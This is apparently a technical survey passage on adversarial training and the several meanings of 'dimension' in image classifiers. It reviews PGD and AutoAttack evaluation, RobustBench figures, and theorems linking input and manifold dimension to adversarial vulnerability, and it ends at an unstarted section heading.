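# Dimensionality-aware adversarial training: methods and evidence

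## Adversarial training and the several meanings of dimension

Dimensionality-aware adversarial training is a loose name for methods that try to make neural networks harder to fool by changing or exploiting dimension, the number of directions in which something can vary. The dimension may be that of the data, the network's internal activations, its weights, or the set of inputs it classifies with confidence. The methods include familiar tools such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), low-rank layers and pruning, as well as versions of adversarial training that choose which layer or directions to perturb.

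In this literature, "dimension" refers to several quantities, and a method that lowers one may leave another unchanged or even raise it. Two findings that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. Researchers who compare trained networks report that the more robust ones have lower-dimensional confident regions, which suggests that reducing dimension would help. Others report that restricting activations or weights to fewer dimensions can make a network easier to fool.

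### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly changed so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, gives the standard example of a stop sign with a few alterations that make an autonomous car's classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign.

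Researchers usually define "slightly" by capping the size of the change with a norm. The L₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Most of the work below uses L∞ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The customary limit is 8/255 of that range, so a channel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once.

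One simple reason to suspect that dimension has something to do with the problem is that the same limit on each coordinate allows a longer perturbation when an image has more coordinates. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) on each of 3,072 coordinates allows a Euclidean length of up to 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. ImageNet images have 150,528 coordinates at the usual size, so even with the smaller customary limit of 4/255, the perturbation can reach a length of about 6.1.

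### The training objective and its inner loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that still dominates. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over inputs x with labels y. Their objective lets an adversary alter each input first:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

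S is the set of allowed perturbations, which for CIFAR-10 is every δ whose coordinates all lie between −8/255 and 8/255. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the value of the whole expression were close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network, however the attacker searched for one.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), used here to increase the loss despite the word "descent". Their CIFAR-10 recipe, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, is as follows.

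1. Start at a random point in the box around the image, at most 8 away from it in every coordinate.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, while the weights stay fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, and move every coordinate of the image by 2 in that direction.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the box back to the edge of the box.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds, then update the weights on the perturbed image with its correct label.

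One round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) ), where α is the step size and Π is the clipping. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, enough to cross most of a box 16 wide. Every update of the weights requires seven extra gradient computations.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, explains why training on the end point of such a climb should help. If the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, a small enough step against the gradient at that maximum lowers the whole objective. Neither condition holds for a real network and a seven-step attack, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

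They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around one image. The final loss values clustered tightly, but the maxima lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. There are therefore many harmful directions around an image, and training against only a few of them requires a reason to think the rest will not matter.

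The attack used in training also has to be reasonably strong. Networks trained on a single gradient step at the full perturbation limit learned to handle those perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every input to the same class, although the same networks learned the task well from clean images. A method that compresses a network therefore starts at some disadvantage, regardless of its effect on dimension.

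Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

### How researchers measure robustness, and how the measurement fails

Those last three figures describe the same network. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any such figure is an upper bound on the true value, since an untried attack may be stronger.

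Different attacks also break different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that are allowed to change only a few pixels. Across all its CIFAR-10 models combined, one attack broke 455 test points that a second missed, and the second broke 263 that the first missed.

Researchers usually run several attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack on this principle. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximize different loss functions, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradient. The settings are the same for every model, so the people who propose a defence cannot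 weaken the test by tuning it badly.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then introduced a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack, because researchers kept overestimating the robustness of their own defences. AutoAttack lowered almost all of the originally published figures.

A common cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, which makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. For instance, a network may contain a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, or its loss may be so flat around the data that the gradient vanishes numerically. PGD then finds nothing. One test is to raise the limit until the attacker can replace the entire image, at which point accuracy must fall to 0%. Mądry and colleagues used a form of this argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7 on the 0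 to 1 scale, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which covers attacks on classifiers for voting, includes a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with the limit at 255/255. The attack had failed, so its results at smaller limits were unreliable too.

Square Attack gives AutoAttack some protection against masking, but a fixed set of attacks is not tailored to a particular defence. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it tests.

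MeanSparse improves robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the gain disappears under an attack adapted to it. MeanSparse is an operator added to an already trained network to suppress small variations of the internal features around their mean, so it belongs to the family of methods that reduce variation in activations. In a copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2 April 2026, the underlying network has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the version with MeanSparse has 75.28%. The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, which is 73.10% for the MeanSparse version. That attack uses the operator as built when it runs the network forwards, and replaces it with a smooth substitute when it computes gradients. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.67% for the underlying network under AutoAttack, while the MeanSparse version has 44.78%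 under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack.

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 figure that still stands is therefore the underlying network's 73.71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and used 300 million additional synthetic images in training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard, gives a top ImageNet score of 62.12% at a limit of 4/255. That model also uses MeanSparse, so the score is probably a little high, as on the two CIFAR datasets. The listed scores may also lag behind what is now possible, since the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) claims to have beaten the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points with a very large network and a dataset of roughly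 a billion images. The leaderboard's record was about 59.6% in 2024, so this would mean roughly 71%.

Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on clean images, a drop that papers often leave out. Bunzel matched 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models were on average 7.59 points less accurate on clean images. A training method that raises robust accuracy by two points and lowers clean accuracy by five may only be trading one for the other.

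### Five quantities that go by the name of dimension

Ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of a space, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The image format determines it, and training does not change it. Xiong and colleagues conclude from the literature that models need more training samples to become robust when their inputs have more dimensions. They caution that reducing the dimension by discarding features also removes some of the information that separates the classes.

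The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of independent directions in which natural inputs vary locally. Photographs of trucks differ in ways such as viewpoint, colour and lighting, but a random change to the pixels of one almost never produces another truck photograph. Salvatore and colleagues estimate about 20 such directions for the images of a single CIFAR-10 class. A change that moves an image away from the low-dimensional set of natural images is an off-manifold perturbation.

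Representation dimension is the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary across the data. In a layer of 512 units, the activations may vary in only 30 directions. If the network has more features to store than a layer has dimensions, the features must share directions and interfere, a condition known as superposition.

The perceptual manifold, or confident region, of a class is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with confidence above a threshold. Salvatore and colleagues write it as the set of x in [0,1]ᴰ with p(c | x) > p₀, where D is the ambient dimension, c the class and p₀ usually 0.9. This set can include static noise as well as recognizable images of the class. Salvatore and colleagues sample it by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient of the log-probability of the class until the confidence passes the threshold.

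In the strict geometric sense, this region has the full ambient dimension if the confidence varies continuously and some input exceeds the threshold, because all inputs very close to that one, in every direction, also exceed it. The estimates measure how evenly the samples spread over the available directions, so a region that is wide in twenty directions and extremely thin in the others gets a low estimate.

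The fifth quantity concerns the weights. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, take the Hessian of the loss, which is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights, and compute from its eigenvalues λᵢ the effective dimensionality

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue far above z adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one far below z adds almost nothing. Eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.1 with z = 1 give 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.09, or about 2. The sum therefore counts the directions in weight space along which a change would noticeably alter the loss, in other words the combinations of weights that the data have pinned down. A network can score low here and still have very wide layers.

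Training methods reach these quantities by different routes.

| Quantity | What varies | Methods that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension | Coordinates of the input | Resizing, projecting or discarding input features |
| Intrinsic dimension of the data | Natural inputs | None changes it by training; adversarial training that separates on-manifold from off-manifold directions makes use of it |
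| Representation dimension | Activations of a layer | Bottlenecks, low-rank layers and pruning of units, which set a ceiling; weight decay, indirectly |
| Dimension of the confident region | Inputs with a confident label | Penalties on confidence away from the data, directly; adversarial training, apparently as a side effect |
| Effective dimensionality | Weights to which the loss is sensitive | Adversarial training, including versions that also perturb the weights; possibly weight decay and pruning |

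The quantities in these rows are related. For example, pruning removes weights, and if it removes whole units, it also lowers the maximum dimension of the representation. But the definitions don't guarantee that the quantities change together, so measuring one doesn't show how the others changed.

### Two estimators

To estimate the dimension of a cloud of points, the simplest tool is the participation ratio. Compute the covariance matrix of the points. Its eigenvalues λⱼ are the variances along the principal directions, and the participation ratio is

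(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the square of the sum is 6² = 36 and the sum of the squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the ratio is 36/18 = 2. The points vary in three directions, but one direction dominates, so the formula gives the other two less weight. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero eigenvalue would give 1.

This count has two known weaknesses. It measures only straight directions, so a thin curve that winds through three-dimensional space can score close to 3 even though one number is enough to locate any point on it. It also cannot exceed N − 1 for a sample of N points, so a high-dimensional set needs a large sample.

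The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (2NN) copes better with curves because it looks only at close neighbours. For each point, take the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the next nearest, and form the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points come from a set of intrinsic dimension d, with roughly constant density at that scale, the share of ratios below μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, and hence log(1 − F(μ)) = −d · log μ

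Sort the N ratios in ascending order, use i/N as the estimate of F for the i-th of them, and fit a straight line through the origin. With sums over i from 1 to N − 1, its slope gives

d ≈ − Σ log μᵢ · log(1 − i/N) / Σ (log μᵢ)²

In high dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours lie at almost the same distance from it. The median ratio of the larger distance to the smaller is 2^(1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. This ratio is about 1.41 when d is 2, 1.035 when d is 20, and 1.0002 when d is 3,000.

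The assumption about density holds only if the two neighbours are close compared with the size of the whole set, and keeping them close requires a sample that grows exponentially with d. In 500 dimensions, even two sample points per direction would take 2⁵⁰⁰ samples, a number with 151 digits. With any sample that a computer can hold, the nearest neighbours are far away, the neighbourhood reaches the edges of the set, and the ratios are larger than the formula predicts, which lowers the estimate of d. Salvatore and colleagues therefore report their 2NN values for confident regions as lower bounds, and trust the estimates only for natural images, where d is small.

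### A one-dimensional representation with an enormous confident region

These quantities can differ widely. For example, a classifier for 3,072-number images might compute a single number, s = w·x, and report a confidence for "truck" that rises smoothly with s. Its representation has dimension 1, the minimum for any network whose output depends on its input.

The classifier is confident wherever s exceeds some threshold, and the inputs that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Any change perpendicular to w leaves s unchanged, and there are 3,071 independent perpendicular directions. Adding as much perpendicular noise to an image of a truck as the pixel range allows therefore does not change the classifier's confidence that it is a truck.

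Salvatore and colleagues' sampling procedure would show this. It starts from uniform noise, with variance 1/12 in every direction, and moves only along w until it reaches the threshold. The samples keep their variance in the other 3,071 directions and have almost none along w, so their participation ratio is about 3,071 (ignoring the clipping of pixel values and the few starting points already past the threshold).

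In a less extreme bottleneck, the first layer is a linear map from the image to k numbers, and the rest of the network receives only those numbers. At least 3,072 − k directions of the input then have no effect on the output. Narrowing that layer from 1,000 units to 100 lowers the maximum dimension of the representation, but it raises the guaranteed number of free directions from 2,072 to 2,972, and so raises the minimum dimension of the confident region.

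A one-number representation can also restrict confidence to a narrow region around a low-dimensional surface. Suppose the classifier computes the distance between the image and a fixed 20-dimensional flat surface, and is confident only when that distance is tiny. The representation again has dimension 1, but the confident region is now a thin region around the surface, with a participation ratio close to 20. The distance changes along every one of the 3,052 directions that lead off the surface, whereas the half-space classifier's number changes along only one direction. A classifier needs some sensitivity to noise to avoid being confident about it, and a linear bottleneck at the input removes that sensitivity.

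These counts also don't determine how easy the half-space classifier is to fool. If w has Euclidean length 1 and puts all its weight on one coordinate, a perturbation within the 8/255 limit can shift s by at most 0.031. If w has the same length but spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, the same limit allows a shift of 1.74, about 55 times as much. In both cases, the representation has dimension 1 and 3,071 directions stay free.

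## What theory proves about dimension and vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, at the start of training, most common architectures behave much like the half-space classifier with evenly spread weights, so larger images make them easier to attack.

### Input gradients and image size

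The argument uses a first-order approximation, in which a small perturbation δ changes the loss by the inner product of δ with the input gradient ∂ₓL. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most ε increases the loss most by changing each one by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The loss then rises by ε‖∂ₓL‖₁, where the L₁ norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Random noise of the same size changes the loss much less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

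Standard initialisation gives each weight of a neuron with D inputs a variance of 1/D, which keeps the variance of the output the same for any number of inputs. The typical magnitude of a weight is then about 1/√D, so the magnitudes of all D weights add up to about √D. For 3,072 inputs and Gaussian weights, the sum is about 44. If the inputs are independent with unit variance, the output also has unit variance. Changing every input by 0.03 moves the output by about 0.03 if the signs of the changes are random, but by about 1.3 if they match the signs of the weights.

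Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this to fully connected and convolutional networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They assume that the weights are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 2/n for a unit with n inputs, and that the ReLUs block half of their inputs regardless of the weights. The proof adds up the contributions of all paths from a pixel to the output. A wider network has more paths, but its smaller weights exactly cancel the increase, so the result depends on D and not on the architecture. Residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged, violate the assumption about variance.

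The L₂ length of the gradient does not grow with D, so under this theorem an attacker with a fixed L₂ limit gains nothing from a larger image. The growth in vulnerability comes from the per-pixel limit, which allows a longer perturbation when there are more pixels.

The theorem holds only at initialisation, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds coordinates but no information. The largest size has 64 times as many coordinates as the original, so the theory predicts an L₁ gradient norm eight times as large. After ordinary training, the norm grew in proportion to √D and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same at every size. Training on PGD examples weakened the growth and, at high enough strength, removed it, but clean accuracy started to fall at about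 that strength.

The training advice is to penalise input gradients. To first order, training on an equal mix of clean images and adversarial images of size ε amounts to adding (ε/2)‖∂ₓL‖ to the loss, where the norm depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, gradient penalties and adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the attacks in that comparison changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, and those in the image-size experiment by at most 0.08%. The customary limit is 8/255, or 3.1%. The first-order approximation is less reliable at that limit, where the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on single gradient steps had no robustness to PGD.

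Shrinking the images is less advisable, since PGD training on a 12-class subset of ImageNet achieved a better trade-off with the original 256-pixel images than with reduced copies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found larger gradients on test images than on training images, with a gap that grew as √D. They suggest that networks may revert to something like their initial gradients away from the training points.

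### Directions in which the data never vary

For a simple network, one can prove that some of the initial sensitivity survives training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that lie exactly in a flat subspace P of the input space, with ℓ directions orthogonal to it. The network has m hidden units and two possible labels:

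N(x) = Σ uᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x)

The sign of N(x) gives the label. The weights wᵢ start as Gaussian vectors with variance 1/D per coordinate. The output weights uᵢ are ±1/√m with random signs and stay fixed while gradient descent trains the wᵢ.

The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of training inputs. Every training input lies in P, so every update does too, and the component of wᵢ orthogonal to P, written ŵᵢ, keeps its initial value throughout training. ŵᵢ has no effect on the loss on the data because it is orthogonal to every input there, but it can affect the network's output when an attacker adds a perturbation that leaves P.

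At a point x₀ in P, the part of the network's input gradient that is orthogonal to P is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active units, meaning those with positive input. Which units are active depends only on the trained parts of the weights, and these are independent of the ŵᵢ. The sum therefore behaves like a sum of independent Gaussian vectors, and with a active units its expected squared length is aℓ/(mD). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length is at least

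√( aℓ / (2mD) )

They report that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If we treat the other 2,856 directions as orthogonal to the data and assume half of the units are active, the bound is about 0.48. The bound hardly changes if the data occupy 20 dimensions instead of 216, since nearly all directions are orthogonal to the data in both cases.

A large gradient does not guarantee that a small perturbation changes the label, so they construct one that does. For an input with a positive score, they add up the ŵᵢ of the units with negative output weights, subtract those of the units with positive output weights, and rescale the result. Independent Gaussian vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each unit responds mainly to its own ŵᵢ in this sum. Units that lower the score receive more input and units that raise it receive less, until the sign flips. The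 same direction works for many inputs. Its length is at most

8√2 · N(x₀) · (m/b) · √(D/ℓ)

where b is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label.

This second theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²D), because the small overlaps between the ŵᵢ accumulate in a wide network. With 3,072 inputs, the condition allows at most eight hidden units, whatever the subspace. The bound on the gradient has no such restriction. The second theorem's constants are also large. If a quarter of the units are active and opposed to the label, the bound is about 47 times N(x₀), while an input with coordinates of size 1 has length 55. The theorem shows that the perturbation becomes small relative to the input as D grows, but it does not guarantee a small perturbation for CIFAR-10.

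### The case for weight decay and its limits

Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller initial weights, or a large enough L₂ penalty on the weights, can make the network much more robust to perturbations orthogonal to the data. Without the penalty, training never changes ŵᵢ, so halving its initial size halves the orthogonal gradient for the same active units. An L₂ penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with learning rate η multiplies ŵᵢ by 1 − ηλ at every step, and no gradient from the data counteracts this. The penalty also shrinks the parts of the weights inside P, but the gradient of the loss restores them as far as classification requires. The orthogonal gradient therefore shrinks relative to the score, so an attacker needs a longer orthogonal perturbation to change the classification.

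The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, both common values, reducing ŵᵢ tenfold takes about 46,000 steps. That is 118 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128, if the learning rate never drops. This is a reason to use heavier weight decay than usual, or to train longer at a high learning rate.

This theorem makes the clearest case for heavy regularisation of any discussed here, but it assumes that the data have no variance outside P. In CIFAR-10, the 2,856 lowest-variance components still hold 5% of the variance, so the loss has a gradient in those directions and training can restore the weights that the penalty removes. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer and a fixed output layer, although experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may behave similarly. Finally, the theorem applies only to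 perturbations orthogonal to P. Attacks within P exploit weights that the classifier needs, and weight decay cannot remove those weights without lowering accuracy.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) raise a more basic objection, that leftover initial weights are not the main cause of vulnerability off the data manifold. They train both layers and consider the limit of infinite training time. In this limit, the weights divided by their overall length approach a maximum-margin solution, in which every weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If the inputs lie exactly in P, so do these vectors. The ŵᵢ do not shrink in absolute terms, but the other weights grow without bound, so the ŵᵢ's share of the overall length falls to zero.

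In practice, training may stop too far short of that limit for it to matter. The gradient of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the score rises, and Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the smallest margin reaches the order of log²D. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation still matters in finite training.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

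Haldar and colleagues use a data model in which a classifier remains vulnerable after training converges. The data form K clusters, each with one of two labels. Each point starts as a signal in d dimensions, which a distance-preserving linear map places in D dimensions. Every point in a cluster then receives the same random displacement, with variance τ² in each of the D coordinates, plus a little noise of its own. The dimension gap is g = D − d.

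The displacements have components outside the d-dimensional signal space, so the converged weights do too. To find an attack direction, one multiplies each cluster's displacement by its label (+1 or −1), adds the results, and keeps the part outside the signal space. Moving an input along this direction makes it resemble the other class in coordinates that contain no signal.

The main theorem assumes that the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, that the noise is bounded, and that there are few clusters relative to d. Under these conditions the network classifies new points correctly with high probability. With equally high probability there is an off-manifold perturbation that fools it, with the following sizes up to constants:

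L₂ size: d / (c√(Kgτ²))

L∞ size: d√(log g) / (cgτ)

Here c is the share of clusters in the smaller class. Under the assumptions, τ² is at most of order d/D. At that limit, the L₂ size levels off near √d/(c√K) as the gap grows, while the L∞ size falls towards zero, roughly as √(log g / g). As with image size, much of this decline comes from the choice of norm, since a perturbation of fixed L₂ length changes each coordinate less when it is spread over more coordinates.

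Calling these directions "off-manifold" is a little misleading. All points in a cluster share the same displacement, which differs from those of other clusters, so it predicts the label and is a valid feature for the network to use on clean data. This also explains why, in simulations with d = 100 and increasing D, small initial weights or weight decay helped only slightly and the networks stayed vulnerable off the manifold. The data support the weights in these directions, so weight decay, which removes unsupported weights, has little effect on them.

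The experiments on images give the theory weaker support. Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits. This raises the ambient dimension (from 784 to 1,156 for a border three pixels wide) but preserves all distances between images. Wider borders reduced the L₂ perturbation needed to fool the network, until the effect levelled off. But the border is identical in every image, so it cannot produce the class-dependent displacements in the theorem. Weights left over from initialization could explain the result instead.

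In another test, they trained networks to separate dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The 2NN estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed near 30, and the networks became more vulnerable to L∞ attacks as resolution rose. But the same limit per pixel allows a perturbation five times as long at 320 pixels as at 64, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the gap.

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) offers a third explanation, which attributes vulnerability to slow learning. If the classes overlap in the directions where the data vary most, a good classifier must also use directions where they vary little. Gradient descent learns those directions slowly because the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others. Adversarial perturbations speed up this learning by adding variance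 in the low-variance directions. Longer ordinary training should then also help, but it did not improve the robustness of networks with batch normalisation, a common method that rescales activations using the statistics of each batch.

### Covering the space around the data

Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the dimension gap, because it surrounds each training point with a ball of allowed perturbations that has the full ambient dimension. This argument does not account for how much of the relevant space the balls fill. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) prove in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that the balls can fill only a tiny share of it.

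In one model, natural data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space, and the manifold's codimension is D − d. An attacker can start from any point on the manifold and move up to a distance ε, so a robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. At best, adversarial training makes the classifier correct within balls of radius ε around the training points.

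If the training points on a flat two-dimensional manifold form a square grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the manifold, the general bound implies that the balls fill at most π/D of the tube. This limit is 31% in 10 dimensions, 3.1% in 100 and 0.1% in 3,072. In high codimension, almost all of the tube's volume lies near its outer surface, nearly ε from the manifold, and a point there is within ε of a training point only if it lies almost directly above one. If the manifold is a 20 × 20 square and ε is 1, a grid of 200 balls covers the square, but covering the tube in 3,072 dimensions takes at least 195,000.

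Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then compare adversarial training with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. In their example, each class lies on a flat piece, and the two pieces are parallel and a distance 2 apart. An attacker moves a point a distance ε off its piece, and the nearest training point of the same class lies a distance δ away along the piece.

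- A learner that guarantees correct labels only within distance 1 of the training points needs √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour classifier only needs that training point to be closer than any point of the other class, so √(ε² + δ²) ≤ 2 − ε, and δ can be as large as 2√(1 − ε).

The number of points needed to cover a d-dimensional piece to within δ grows as δ⁻ᵈ. The first learner therefore needs (2/√(1 + ε))ᵈ times as many points, which is at least 2^(d/2), or 1,024 when d = 20. This ratio depends on the intrinsic dimension d and is the same for any D.

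These results describe the worst learner that meets the guarantee, one whose labels outside the balls may be arbitrary. Real networks usually extend their predictions some way beyond the training perturbations. The results also do not make nearest neighbours a practical defence for photographs, because the guarantee needs a dense sample of the manifold. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, which is about 1.5 points per direction when spread over 20 dimensions.

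The results are more convincing on synthetic data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell sampled 1,000 points from each of two concentric circles and embedded them in spaces of increasing dimension. As the dimension increased, normally trained networks became steadily less robust to L₂ attacks, while a nearest-neighbour classifier classified the same adversarial examples well.

The training advice is to use more data, or to fit the perturbations to the shape of the manifold instead of using equal balls around the training points. A further theorem shows that a network can be too simple to be robust. Suppose two classes lie on concentric spheres, and a ReLU network must resist L₂ perturbations almost as long as half the gap between them. The network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, and the number of regions it needs grows exponentially with D. For spheres of radius 1 and 3 in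 21 dimensions and perturbations of length 0.9, the lower bound is about 110 million regions. A deep network can produce many regions from few weights, so this bound does not set a minimum number of weights. It does show that a robust boundary can require much more complexity than an accurate one, which is a concern for any method that compresses the network.

### The ellipsoid model

The theorems discussed so far start from the dimension of the data or the input, whereas Salvatore and colleagues start from that of the confident region. To explain why a high-dimensional region should be easy to reach, they use a toy model that treats the region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The ellipsoid's centre c and the starting image x are both uniformly random points in the cube [0,1]ᴰ. The model gives the expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid.

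Each coordinate of x and of c has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference x − c has mean zero and variance 1/6. The component of this difference perpendicular to the flat d-dimensional space containing the ellipsoid has D − d independent directions, so its expected squared length is (D − d)/6. Moving to another point of the ellipsoid cannot shorten this component.

The other part lies within that flat space. Its expected squared length is d/6, and when d is large, its actual length is nearly always close to √(d/6). Salvatore and colleagues replace the ellipsoid with a sphere whose radius R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. If √(d/6) is less than R, this part of the difference ends inside the sphere and adds nothing to the distance. Otherwise it sticks out by √(d/6) − R. Together,

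E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

For their numerical example they draw the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30. The mean square is then 372, and R is about 19.3. With D = 3,072, the formula gives:

| d | (D − d)/6 | Radius term | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 508.7 | 0 | 508.7 |
| 1,000 | 345.3 | 0 | 345.3 |
| 3,000 | 12.0 | 9.4 | 21.4 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

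Salvatore and colleagues report an expected squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids, which agrees with the formula, and about 50 for full-dimensional ones, which does not. The discrepancy arises because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which averages away the short axes, where a random point can stick out a long way. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52, so the reported 50 seems right and presumably comes from their simulation, while the formula is too low by a factor of more than four.

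Both values put the region beyond an attacker's reach. The largest perturbation within the 8/255 limit has a length of 1.74, or about 3 when squared. The unsquared distance to the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about 7, four times as far as the attacker can move. The model shows that random points lie closer to a high-dimensional region than to a low-dimensional one with similar radii, but not that adversarial examples exist within the usual limit.

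Even in the model, high dimension alone does not bring the region close. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with all semi-axes equal to 1 has an expected squared distance of about 468, close to the value for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone cannot determine the distance.

The model also predicts far too much robustness for regions of intermediate dimension. The perpendicular term alone exceeds 3 unless d is at least 3,054. The most robust networks measured have confident regions with a participation ratio of about 250, which would put the squared distance near 470. Yet attacks within 8/255 still make these networks misclassify more than a quarter of test images. Several of the model's simplifications could explain this error. Natural images are not random points, and real confident regions are neither ellipsoids nor perfectly flat. An attacker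 also only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, which is usually much closer than the region where the network is 90% confident of another class.

### Questions that remain for deep networks

None of these theorems varies the dimension of a network's internal representation, so they do not directly predict how bottlenecks or low-rank layers affect vulnerability. The results on spheres are relevant to pruning only because they concern how complex a robust boundary must be.

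These results also leave open why trained deep networks are sensitive in directions where natural images hardly vary. If leftover initial weights are the cause, weight decay or a smaller initialisation should remove much of the sensitivity with little loss of clean accuracy. If those directions help predict the class, the same measures should reduce the sensitivity only slightly, and removing it should lower clean accuracy. If slow learning is the cause, longer training alone should reduce the sensitivity. All three causes may well contribute, in proportions that vary with the layer and the dataset. The weight-decay experiments later in the report test the first explanation, though robust accuracy alone cannot show which directions an attack used.

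Even a network with no off-manifold sensitivity might not be robust to L₂-limited attacks. The theorem of Haldar and colleagues also gives a successful perturbation within the signal space. Its L₂ size is of order √d/(c√K), the same as that of the off-manifold perturbation at the largest allowed τ².

Most of these proofs use the L₂ norm, but most of the experiments below use L∞, and robustness under one does not ensure robustness under the other. For two concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the decision boundary farthest from the data in L∞ is closer to the data in L₂ than the best L₂ boundary is, by a factor that grows as √D.

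## Comparing networks by the size of their confident regions

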